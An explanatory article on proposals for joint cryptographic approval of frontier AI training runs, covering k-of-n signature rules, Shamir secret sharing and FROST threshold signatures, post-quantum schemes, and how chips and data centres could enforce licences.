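# Joint cryptographic approval of frontier AI training runs, and what happens when an approver is absent

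## What joint approval of a training run means

Joint cryptographic approval is a proposal to require the consent of several independent parties for the largest AI training runs. Each party would hold a secret key, and the training chips would start only after enough of the parties had used their keys to approve the run. The same arrangement could govern the release of the finished model. The idea is part of compute governance, the attempt to steer AI development by controlling the computing power it needs. Nobody has publicly shown a working version. One difficulty is that a party whose signature is required may not respond, for example because it has lost its key or because its government has stopped talking to the others.

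### Why a training run could have a start switch

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Training gradually adjusts those numbers so that the model gets better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. A frontier training run is one at or beyond the largest scale attempted so far. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Another increase of that size by 2030, which Belfield considers possible, would take tens of millions of chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 and 5 gigawatts of power, roughly what a city of a million people uses.

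One H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so GPT-4's training would have taken a single chip more than 600 years. Developers therefore spread a run over thousands of chips, and it can still take months. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, which for now requires very high-bandwidth connections between them (Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human*, 2025), so developers put them in one data centre.

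This physical bulk makes a switch conceivable. Nobody can copy a building full of chips the way they can easily copy data, an algorithm or a trained model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four useful properties of computing power. Outsiders can detect it, suppliers can exclude people from it, anyone can count it, and very few firms produce it. According to Aguirre, ASML alone makes the machines that etch the relevant chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips. If these two firms and the handful of chip designers they serve built a check into every high-end chip, it would reach nearly every developer capable of a frontier run.

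All this assumes that the most capable AI will continue to need enormous clusters. Belfield states this assumption and grants that the case weakens if scaling stops producing better models, or if developers learn to train well on scattered machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups already train models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though such models are small by frontier standards. Sastry and colleagues concede that a given level of ability takes less computing power every year, but they argue that the most capable models will still come from the few developers who can afford the most chips, as long as scaling keeps working. If they are right, a start switch would control frontier training but do much less about developers willing to reach the same level of ability a few years later.

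### Signatures and the k-of-n rule

An approver would consent to a run with a digital signature. The approver first generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key, then keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the chips, or the equipment that controls them, so that they can check the approver's signatures. To approve a run, the approver feeds the private key and a message *m* describing the run into a signing algorithm, which returns a signature *s*. Anyone with the public key can then run a checking algorithm on *m* and *s* to see whether the signature is valid. Nobody should be able to produce a valid *s* without the private key. A signature made for one message also fails the check with any other message, so a signature on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can't be used to approve a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

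The guarantee is only as strong as the mathematics of the cryptographic scheme in use. In a joint statement of December 2026, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the schemes. They said that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, and that they are hurrying to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. Chips are harder to update because, as Ansari points out, when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

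Suppose a developer (A) wants to begin a frontier run. A, its national regulator (B), an independent auditor (C), the regulator of a second state (D) and an international body (E) each hold a key. The chips will start once any three of the five have signed. This 3-of-5 rule is one case of the k-of-n rule, under which approval requires any k of the n named approvers to sign.

A quorum is a set of approvers large enough to approve a run. Here, any three of the five approvers are enough, which gives ten possible trios. If D and E never answer, A, B and C can still approve the run. If C doesn't answer either, the run can't be approved, because A and B can provide only two signatures. Any three approvers who withhold their signatures, whatever the reason, form a blocking set that makes approval impossible. Under a k-of-n rule, a blocking set needs n − k + 1 members, which here is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3.

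The three-of-five rule is a slightly weaker check than it sounds. A will presumably always sign its own application, so in practice the run needs signatures from only two of the other four parties. Any three signatures are enough, so A, B and C can approve a run with no foreign party involved. Their approval is an even weaker check if C is an auditor whom A picked and pays.

Such a system has to balance security against availability. Security means resistance to approvals that lack the consent the designers meant to require. For example, a thief who has copied B's and C's keys still needs a third. Availability means that an applicant can get approval in time when enough approvers would consent. If C, D and E read A's application and refuse, the run does not start and the system has worked. But if D and E refuse while C would sign but cannot reach its key, availability has failed. Nobody inside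 the data centre can tell these two cases apart, because in both they see only that two signatures have arrived and a third has not.

### The proposal since 2024

Sastry and colleagues described the idea in February 2024, as one of twelve illustrative mechanisms in a long survey. Several parties would share control over a metaphorical "start switch", or a governing third party would hold it. Digital "votes" and "vetoes" would determine how large amounts of computing power are used, both for training and for inference, the running of a finished model. The survey's nineteen authors, who came from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, disagreed about which of the twelve mechanisms would be desirable. They describe this one as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios.

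The survey covers the engineering only briefly. Chip makers would modify hardware and software so that processing begins only when all parties have signed the workload. They would do this with a multisignature, in which each approver contributes a separate signature. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the keys. Sastry and colleagues cite the locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent. A veto restrains the developer, but they worry that it also gives great power to whoever holds it.

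The votes and signatures in this account imply different approval rules. A vote suggests that fewer than all the parties can approve a run. Requiring a signature from *all* parties is an n-of-n rule, which lets any one party block a run. Under that rule, if E's office closes for two weeks, A has to wait until it reopens.

Later in 2024, Belfield, one of the nineteen, took up the all-parties version as a chip feature under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chips for a training run would start working only once every party had approved the workload, which Belfield calls "akin to distributing a veto". The main benefit in that setting is to discourage smuggling, because a diverted chip would be of little use to a buyer who could not get the approvals. Belfield places such features in the third phase of the treaty's development because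 chip designers need time to add them without losing efficiency or security.

Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, describes chips that do only as much work as a remote "governor" has licensed. The governor would by default be the company that sold the chips. A footnote adds that a designer could instead require signed messages from N of M governors, so that several parties share control and approval need not be unanimous. This is a k-of-n rule. Aguirre says nothing more about it, including how to choose N or who the governors should be. Ansari's survey mentions a variant from Petrie and colleagues, in which either all or a majority of a defined set of governments must approve a chip's licence.

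Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, gives the fullest assessment so far of whether joint approval could be built. In a survey of twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI, Ansari rates each as "currently deployable" (products or functional prototypes exist), "near-term" (needs engineering but no new research), "requires R&D" (plausible but lacks a working prototype), or "speculative" (no clear path to implementation). Ansari rates multiparty control of training runs as speculative, noting that no prototype exists. The entry lists four open questions: how to manage the keys, how to handle timeouts when a signatory doesn't respond, how to select the signatories, and how much delay the procedure would add.

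This rating is one author's reading of the published literature, so it would not reflect an unpublished prototype, and Ansari deliberately took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed. It is still informative to compare it with the same survey's rating for remote licensing of chips by a single authority, which is a step or two higher. Ansari rates that as near-term where it can build on security features already on sale, and as requiring R&D where it must withstand a hostile state. The lower rating for joint approval seems to be due less to the signature check than to everything around it. Three of the four open questions concern how people and institutions would behave, and the survey gives half a line to the absent approver.

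### Starting, continuing and deploying

The word "approval" covers three different decisions, and the cost of a missing signature is different for each.

Sastry and colleagues have in mind approval to start a run. No model exists yet, so the approvers review a plan. Belfield imagines that developers would begin by notifying the government of a planned run, later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually need a regulator's pre-approval, much as is required for a rocket launch. The submission would probably include evidence of expected capabilities and risks, information security details, and testing plans. If an approver is missing at this stage, the developer loses time, and an expensive cluster stands idle or does other work.

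The idea of approval to continue comes from Aguirre's metering, in which the governor licenses a certain amount of computation and the user then needs fresh permission. If the increments are small, permission becomes nearly continuous, and the governor can switch a model off by withholding it. The approvers could see more than at the start, since part of the training would already have happened, but they would have to be present for every renewal. In the 3-of-5 example, a run that needed weekly renewal for three months would need about thirteen quorums instead of one, and a single week without a third signature would halt it partway through.

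Approval to deploy concerns a model that already exists. Belfield treats it as a separate "release gate", where a regulator would decide based on independent tests and could require more tests or further safeguards. Aguirre also separates the two stages. For AI that combines strong autonomy, generality and intelligence, Aguirre proposes that a national authority approve a safety and security plan before training, then require a much more demanding safety case before deployment, with guarantees that the risk stays within set bounds. A system strong in only two of the three would only need to be registered with the authority before training, but would need a safety case and independent audits before release. A system strong in only one would need nothing before training and possibly a safety case before release.

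This last approval rests on the best evidence, but Aguirre objects to relying on it alone because a finished system, especially an expensive one, creates enormous pressure to use it, and somebody may leak or steal it in the meantime. Theft isn't a risk if the run never starts, but a delay at the release gate is safe only if the developer can guard the weights until the release is approved.

### What exists in December 2026

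At present, the company that will carry out a frontier training run decides whether to begin it. According to Ansari's summary, the EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Both arrangements depend on what companies report or volunteer, and neither prevents chips from running without a signed approval.

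The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of "controls and audits". Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, empower an internal team to check whether this monitoring works, and engage an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

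Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, it lacks penalties, a federal agency to supervise compliance, standards for auditors' independence, a government role in choosing auditors, and a duty to publish their findings. It also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

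The signatories have since added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian account of the meeting, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

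If the companies keep to this timetable, developer A will enter 2027 with an auditor, C, that it chose itself and a board committee that reads C's reports. B, D and E have no part in the accord, and C has no key. C can warn the board that a run looks dangerous, and the board can stop the run, but if the board does nothing, the run goes ahead. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. That would make the audits compulsory, but A alone would still decide whether to start a run.

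## How several parties produce one approval

In the 3-of-5 example, the developer (A), its national regulator (B), the auditor (C), the foreign regulator (D) and the international body (E) need to turn three consents into data that a chip can check. They could each sign the request separately, and the chip would count the signatures. Or they could divide a single key among the five of them, so that the chip checks only one signature. Three approvers can then either reassemble the key and sign with it, or each use their own piece and combine the results.

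### Counting separate signatures

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), propose placing a guarantee processor beside each AI chip. This small, tamper-protected processor checks signatures and enforces rules on what the chip may do. The rules will need updates, and an attacker could switch them off with a forged one, so the processor accepts an update only if k of n named parties have signed it. The paper gives code for counting the signatures. The same count would work for a training run if the parties signed a description of the run instead of an update.

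The processor holds the number k and a table of authorised signers with their public keys. It receives the update and a list of signatures, each labelled with a signer's name, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a hash of the update, a 256-bit fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file.
2. Start an empty set of valid signers.
3. Take the next signature on the list. Skip it if the name is not in the table, or if the name is already in the set.
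4. Look up that signer's public key and check the signature against the hash. If it is valid, add the name to the set.
5. Accept the update as soon as the set contains k names. Refuse it if the list runs out first.

The test for repeated names stops A from reaching the threshold of three by submitting its own signature three times. It only compares names, though, so A has two votes if A and a subsidiary both have entries in the table. The loop also ends at the k-th valid signature, so a log of the accepted names may leave out a fourth party that also signed.

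The approvers never have to interact with one another. B can sign on Monday and D three weeks later, and if D does not answer, A can submit E's signature instead.

### Dividing one key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to build a k-of-n rule into the key itself by hiding the key in a polynomial and giving each party one point on its curve. Two points fix a straight line and three fix a quadratic, so a 3-of-5 rule uses a quadratic. In general, a k-of-n rule uses a polynomial of degree k − 1.

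Suppose the key is 11, and that all arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. A dealer picks two random numbers, 3 and 5, and forms

f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17).

The key is f(0). The dealer gives A the value f(1), B the value f(2), and so on. C's value is f(3) = 11 + 9 + 45 = 65, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 17. The five key shares are 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15.

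To recover the key, any three parties multiply their shares by certain weights and add the results. The weight for party i, named after the mathematician Lagrange, depends on who else is taking part:

λᵢ = the product of xⱼ / (xⱼ − xᵢ) over the other participants j.

If A, C and D take part, with x = 1, 3 and 4, the weights are

- A: 3/(3 − 1) × 4/(4 − 1) = 2
- C: 1/(1 − 3) × 4/(4 − 3) = −2
- D: 1/(1 − 4) × 3/(3 − 4) = 1

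and the sum is 2 × 2 − 2 × 14 + 1 × 1 = −23, which is 11 modulo 17.

Without D, A and C learn nothing about the key. From the same weights they can work out that the key equals D's share plus 10, but D's share could be any number from 0 to 16, and so could the key. More computing power would not help them, because their two shares don't contain the missing information. Real systems replace 17 with a prime of about 250 bits, so that nobody can try every key.

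Rebuilding the key removes much of this protection. The machine that collects the three shares then holds the key, 11, and can sign anything with it. A, C and D meant to approve only one run, but malware on that machine could copy the key and approve every later run without them, using valid signatures. If a run needed thirteen weekly renewals, a thief would have thirteen chances to copy the key. A thief could also steal it from the dealer, which knows the key from the start.

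A false share is also a problem. If C reports 13 instead of 14, the sum gives 13 as the key. The approvers will notice that this key does not match their public key, but plain Shamir sharing gives them no way to find out whose share was wrong.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

With a threshold signature, the holders of k key shares together produce one ordinary-looking signature without the rebuilding step, so the key never exists in one place. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies such a scheme in full.

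FROST requires each approver to hold a Shamir share from the outset. A dealer can hand these out, but Connolly and colleagues point out that everyone then has to trust the dealer to pick good random numbers, keep the key confidential and delete it afterwards. Two rival states may not agree on anybody for that job. Distributed key generation removes the need for one, and Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, describes the basic procedure. Each approver invents a random polynomial, sends every other approver the value of that polynomial at the recipient's number, and adds up the values it receives. In the example it could go like this:

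| Approver | Its secret polynomial | Value it gives A (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 7x + 2x² | 13 |
| B | 16 + 5x + 9x² | 13 |
| C | 3 + 12x + x² | 16 |
| D | 8 + 2x + 14x² | 7 |
| E | 14 + 11x + 13x² | 4 |
| Sum (mod 17) | 11 + 3x + 5x² | 2 |

A ends up with the share 2, as before, but nobody has seen the polynomial in the bottom row. A knows only its own polynomial and the numbers in the last column. Porechna adds two precautions. The approvers must commit to their random choices before anyone reveals a contribution, because otherwise the last to act could steer the result. They must also check that the shares all lie on one polynomial of the right degree.

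FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which use a set of points that anyone can add together. Given a fixed public point G and a number s, it is easy to compute s·G, which is G added to itself s times. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from s·G to s on an ordinary computer, a task called the discrete logarithm problem. The private key is s and the public key is P = s·G. To sign a message m alone, a signer picks a random one-time number r, called a nonce, and computes

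R = r·G,  c = H(R, P, m),  z = r + c·s,

where H is a hash function. The signature is the pair (R, z). Anyone can recompute c and test whether z·G = R + c·P, which holds because both sides equal r·G + c·s·G. The nonce hides s inside z.

FROST splits this sum among the signers. A coordinator, which needs no secrets, picks which signers take part and passes messages between them. Suppose it picks A, C and D.

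In round one, each signer i chooses two nonces, uᵢ and vᵢ, and keeps them secret. It sends the coordinator the points Uᵢ = uᵢ·G and Vᵢ = vᵢ·G.

In round two, the coordinator sends every signer the message m and the list L of all the points from round one. Each signer checks that it is willing to sign m, and then computes

ρᵢ = H₁(P, m, L, i)
R = the sum of Uⱼ + ρⱼ·Vⱼ over all participants j
c = H₂(R, P, m)
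zᵢ = uᵢ + ρᵢ·vᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c

Here H₁ and H₂ are hash functions, sᵢ is the signer's key share and λᵢ is its Lagrange weight. The coordinator adds the three values zᵢ to get z, and (R, z) is the finished signature.

With the small numbers from above, suppose c is 2 and the nonce parts uᵢ + ρᵢ·vᵢ are 5 for A, 9 for C and 6 for D. A sends 5 + 2 × 2 × 2 = 13. C sends 9 − 2 × 14 × 2 = −47, which is 4 modulo 17, and D sends 6 + 1 × 1 × 2 = 8. The total is 25, or 8 modulo 17. A lone signer with the key 11 and the nonce 5 + 9 + 6 = 20 would compute 20 + 2 × 11 = 42, which is also 8 modulo 17. The three signers got the same answer without any of them using the key 11. Each signer's machine multiplied its share by λᵢ·c and added a fresh nonce before sending the result.

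The factor ρᵢ ties each signer's nonces to this message and this list of participants. Earlier Schnorr-based threshold schemes lacked that protection and were open to forgery. Each signer must also use a nonce pair only once, because a few replies made with the same pair give an attacker enough equations to solve for that signer's key share. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a dishonest coordinator and two dishonest approvers still cannot forge a signature if the honest signers follow these rules.

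However, the coordinator or any participant can stall the process. Once A, C and D are on the list, all three have to finish. If D stops responding after round one, the replies from A and C are useless because they were computed for that particular trio. Replacing D with B, for example, would change A's weight from 2 to 3. The group has to start again unless it uses an extension that handles dropouts, such as ROAST. Connolly and colleagues leave the surrounding software to detect who has stopped responding.

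### What the choice changes

The sizes in this table are for Ed25519, a common scheme with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures. FROST can produce signatures that an ordinary Ed25519 checker accepts.

| | Counted signatures | Shamir key, rebuilt to sign | FROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Visible in the approval | Not visible | Not visible in the signature |
| Size of a 3-of-5 approval | 192 bytes, plus names | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
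| What the chip stores | Five public keys (160 bytes), names and the rule | One public key (32 bytes) | One public key (32 bytes) |
| Replacing a member | New table on every chip | New shares, no change to the chips | New shares, no change to the chips |
| What a thief needs | Three private keys | Three shares, or access to the machine that rebuilds the key | Three shares |

Signature size hardly matters here, because a frontier run would need one approval, or perhaps one a week. Saving 128 bytes per signature is worthwhile on a blockchain that stores millions of them.

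Accountability matters much more. After a dangerous run, B's government may want to know whether B approved it, and a FROST signature by A, B and C looks the same as one by A, D and E. The coordinator could keep a record of who took part, but the record is only as reliable as the signature scheme. Wang, Tan and colleagues, who work for a blockchain company, explain in *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (2026) that only schemes at the highest of the five security levels they discuss protect an honest signer from being framed for a forgery. Standard FROST, with a trusted dealer, reaches the level below. It can reach the highest level if every signer adds an ordinary signature of its own, but signers then need the separate keys that a threshold signature was supposed to make unnecessary. Their modified version of FROST2, a faster variant of FROST, reaches the highest level without those extra keys.

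Even this protection assumes that fewer than k signers are dishonest. If A, B and C pool their shares, they have three points on a quadratic and can calculate any other point on it. For D's share they get 2 − 3 × 3 + 3 × 14 = 35, or 1 modulo 17, which matches D's actual share. They could then run a session in which D appears to take part. They were already a quorum, so this gives them no new power to approve runs, but it lets them shift blame to D. If each signer had a separate key, pooling their keys would not let A, B and C sign as D.

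Counted signatures prove only who consented. Petrie and Aarne note that showing a signature proves that somebody signed an update. Proving that somebody did not sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key.

A divided key makes it easier to replace a member but harder to stop former members from signing. If E leaves and an international successor takes over, the remaining approvers can distribute new shares of the same key, and the chips keep the public key they already have. With counted signatures, every chip needs a new table. But because the divided key has not changed, three former members who kept their old shares can still rebuild the old polynomial and sign. The approvers have to trust departing members to delete their shares, whereas a chip with an updated table rejects a former member's signature whatever that member has kept. A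 quorum could also give shares to newcomers, and neither the chips nor anyone outside the group could detect it.

Porechna, who works for a digital-asset custody company, proposes that each approver sign with an ordinary key and also contribute a share of a one-time secret, which the group prepared in advance. The checking device accepts an approval only if it has the signatures and the shares give a correct result. A thief with three signing keys but no shares therefore fails, and the device can still identify who signed. However, the approvers have to prepare a stock of one-time secrets, and the checking system has to keep a record of which ones have been used, across every chip that might receive the approval. The design is for withdrawals and similar transactions, and nobody has adapted it to AI chips.

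For five approvers and infrequent approvals, counted signatures look like the better default. Sastry and colleagues also meant counted signatures when they proposed a multisignature for the start switch. FROST would make more sense if the chips could hold only one key, or if nobody could update them after delivery.

### Rules that depend on who signs

A rule that takes account of who has signed can prevent A, B and C from approving a run without a foreign party.

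One option is to give B and D two votes each and the others one, and to require five of the seven votes for approval. A, B and C together then have only four votes, which is too few. A, B and D can approve, and so can A, B, C and E. The drawback is that if D is absent, all four of the others have to sign.

A rule can also make one member mandatory, for example by requiring E and any two others. E is then a blocking set on its own. A less strict version requires one signature from each of several groups, such as A, one of B and C, and one of D and E. The two foreign parties, D and E, can then stand in for each other. If neither answers, the run cannot start, even though A, B and C could have approved it under the plain rule.

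With counted signatures, each of these rules takes only a small change to the code. The final test adds up votes, checks for E's name, or checks for a name from each group, and the loop runs until the whole rule is satisfied. Petrie and Aarne allow for such rules and suggest different thresholds for different decisions, such as a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to change one setting within fixed limits. A start switch could likewise require three signatures for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and four for 10²⁷.

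Each approval rule needs its own way of dividing the key. For weighted votes, the approvers use a polynomial of degree four with seven points on it, and B and D get two points each. To require one signature from each group, they write the key as a sum, such as 11 = 4 + 9 + 15 modulo 17, and give 4 to A, 9 to both B and C, and 15 to both D and E. To make E's approval mandatory, they split the key into two numbers, give one to E, and make Shamir shares of the other for the rest. Schnorr signing can in principle use any of these divisions, because a Schnorr signature is a sum of the signers' contributions. However, Connolly and colleagues specify only the plain k-of-n rule, so a designer would have to work out any other scheme and prove it secure. The degree of the polynomial also fixes the threshold, so requiring three signatures for one size of run and four for another would take two separate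 keys.

A chip could combine the two approaches by storing one FROST key for the domestic approvers and another for the foreign ones, and requiring a signature under each. The signatures would show that both groups had consented, but not which members had.

### The state of the standards

The FROST specification appeared in June 2024 as RFC 9591. It records the consensus of a cryptography research group and is not an internet standard, although the RFC series also contains those standards. It carries the series' usual warning that such results might not be suitable for deployment. The main text does not specify how to generate keys, and an appendix describes only the method that uses a trusted dealer.

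NIST is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 it published the final version of its request for submissions, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). Teams must present a preview of their scheme before submitting a full package, which must contain a technical specification, an open-source implementation, a report on experiments and notes on any patent claims.

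*Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026), a post on the project's forum, reports 26 preview write-ups from 23 teams in the first round, and NIST scheduled another 24 talks for the third round, in September and October 2026. Public analysis of the submissions will feed into a report, but will not lead directly to a standard. Brandão and Peralta write that the report "may include recommendations for future processes". A chip designer who wants a NIST-approved threshold signature will probably have to wait several years, while approved ordinary signatures are available now.

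### Keys that have to last

If the keys or the checking method are fixed in a chip's hardware, they and the mathematics behind them have to stay secure for at least as long as the chip is useful for frontier development. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of AI chips remains useful for this purpose for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor comes out.

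FROST would not be secure against an attacker with a large quantum computer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Digital Signatures* (Sedghighadikolaei and Yavuz, 2023) explains that Shor's algorithm would let such a machine solve discrete logarithms efficiently. The attacker could then calculate s from the public key P that every chip stores, without stealing any shares, so adding approvers would not help. Separate Ed25519 keys have the same weakness, except that the attacker would have to break three of them. OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the schemes in which they found weaknesses in December 2026, so it is unclear whether discrete logarithms are affected even without a quantum computer.

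NIST has standardised two kinds of quantum-resistant signature, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Five approvers could use either one today by signing separately. The smallest version of ML-DSA has 2,420-byte signatures and 1,312-byte public keys, so a chip would store about 6.6 kilobytes of keys and receive about 7.3 kilobytes of signatures for each three-signature approval.

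Threshold versions are much harder to make. For SLH-DSA, Porechna cites a proof that no threshold protocol can treat the hash function as a black box. The signers would have to either compute the hash jointly on secret inputs, which Porechna considers too demanding to be practical, or rely on a trusted setup and large amounts of data prepared in advance.

Lattice signatures conflict with Shamir's method for a different reason. Their security depends on the numbers in a signature being small. *LaTSEC* (Arzaki, Esgin and colleagues, 2026) explains that Shamir shares are spread evenly over all possible values and that Lagrange weights can be large, so a signer's contribution is neither small nor safe to reveal. Some schemes hide each contribution under a random mask, but the coordinator then can't check contributions individually and needs an additional procedure to find out which signer caused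 a signature to fail.

Other schemes keep every share small but give each party more of them. In the simplest, replicated sharing, the key is a sum of small pieces. A 3-of-5 rule needs ten pieces, one for each pair of approvers, and each piece goes to everyone except that pair. Any two approvers together therefore lack one piece, which every other approver holds, so any three have all ten. Each approver holds six pieces, which is manageable, but with 60 approvers and a threshold of seven, each would hold about 45 million.

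Arzaki and colleagues designed LaTSEC, published in November 2026, to solve this storage problem for large groups. Each of 60 parties keeps a single share of 14.3 KiB, and anyone can check each party's contributions directly. But the scheme has separate thresholds for security and signing. It is secure against only six corrupted parties but needs 46 to sign, so no approval is possible if any 15 are absent. It also requires a trusted dealer and three rounds of messages. It would be a poor choice for approving training runs, where availability is already the weak point.

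A body of five approvers has little need for such a scheme. The other new lattice designs wouldn't save it much space either, because the ones Arzaki and colleagues compare produce signatures of 10 to 47 kilobytes, which is larger than three separate ML-DSA signatures combined.

The more promising research aims to produce threshold signatures that an ordinary ML-DSA checker would accept. Arzaki and colleagues report that current versions either need more rounds of signing or work only for small groups, but the start switch needs only a small group. One version, Mithril, was among the previews at NIST's January workshop, according to *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*, a notice from PQShield, a company involved in the work. Chip designers don't have to wait for this research, because a chip that can check ordinary ML-DSA signatures could count separate signatures at first and accept a threshold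 signature later, after an update to its keys and its rule.

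## How chips and data centres would enforce an approval

The three signatures can control a training run only if some piece of equipment blocks the job without them. The developer must be unable to switch that check off, even though it owns or rents the equipment. The check could sit in the software that assigns jobs in a data centre, in the firmware of existing chips, in new circuits spread through each chip, or in a guarantee processor beside each chip.

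### From request to running chips

Suppose A wants to use 40,000 chips for 13 weeks. If each chip averages a third of an H100's peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run will take about 10²⁶ FLOP. The approvers sign for the whole run, but each chip must check separately whether it may work. For this check, it needs an operating licence, a signed message that permits one chip to do a limited amount of work.

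Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, specifies how a chip would ask for a licence and check it, but leaves open who decides. With the 3-of-5 rule added, the exchange could go like this:

1. A sends the approvers a description of the run, with the identity numbers of the 40,000 chips and the amount of work planned.
2. Each chip generates a 128-bit random number, called a challenge. A collects the challenges and forwards them.
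3. A, B and D approve the description and sign a licence for each challenge.
4. A loads the licences onto the chips. Each chip checks that its licence contains its own current challenge and three valid signatures.
5. The chip adds the amount in the licence to its allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.
6. The chip subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it performs. If the allowance reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the chip stops.

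The challenge prevents A from using a licence twice. If A saves last week's licence and loads it again, the chip will reject it because the challenge has changed. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the probability that a new challenge matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁵.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simpler exchange that uses serial numbers. The chip accepts a licence only if it names that chip and has a higher number than any licence the chip has used. The approvers can sign these licences in advance, so A could store a month's supply and train without interruption if D were away for a week. But A could also use stored licences to keep training after the approvers had decided to stop the run. To limit this, Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators ask for proof that the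 chip has used its old ones.

With challenges, A can't stockpile licences, but the run depends on the approvers at unplanned moments because a chip's allowance returns to zero when it loses power. After a power cut, all 40,000 chips would need new licences, however much of the week's allowance was left.

In both versions the chip fails closed, meaning that it stops if it receives no valid licence. Petrie argues that an off-switch has to work this way, because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a chip in an unknown location if its owner has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet.

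The number of signatures is a practical problem. Petrie's example of a licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which an H100 uses in about a week. At one licence per chip per week, A's run needs 520,000 licences and 1.56 million signatures. An official at B would have to approve the run once and leave a server to sign the licences, but B's key would then stay online, where it is easier to steal. The approvers could instead sign a single hash computed from all 40,000 challenges. Each chip would receive those signatures and a proof, about half a kilobyte long, that its challenge went into the hash. The chip would need extra circuitry to check the proof. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open question.

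A licence of this kind allows a chip to work but does not specify what it works on, so A could obtain licences for the approved run and use them to train a different model. Petrie leaves licences for particular workloads to future research.

### The job scheduler

The scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to machines in a data centre. A cloud provider could program it to hold any job above a certain size until three approvers have signed the job's description. Providers already suspend accounts and restrict which chips a customer may use, and Ansari cites an assessment that such controls are "highly feasible" and "widely used". No published scheduler appears to check joint signatures, but adding this check would be a small programming task. The scheduler also receives the job's code and settings, so it could compare them with what the approvers signed.

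This would stop a customer who rents chips, or an employee who launches a run without permission, but not an administrator of the machines, who can alter the scheduler or start a job without using it. If A owns the data centre, A therefore controls the check on its own runs. Ansari points out that a customer can also move to a provider in a less regulated country, and that the method doesn't cover chips that a developer runs on its own premises.

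Confidential computing could at least give the approvers evidence of what happened. It is a set of hardware protections that stop even a machine's owner from reading or altering the work in progress. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software it loaded. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing attested records of how a developer trained a model, but note that such records do not prevent a developer from running other software with no record. B could punish A for this afterwards if B noticed that the record was missing.

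### Licences on existing chips

Offline licensing moves the check into the chip, so it works in any data centre, with or without an internet connection. Researchers led by Gabriel Kulp at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed a version in 2024. O'Gara and colleagues explain that it has three parts: a licence that sets a limit, a meter that measures use, and a throttling action that restricts the chip once it reaches the limit. The meter could measure clock cycles, arithmetic operations, data transfers or energy, many of which current chips track.

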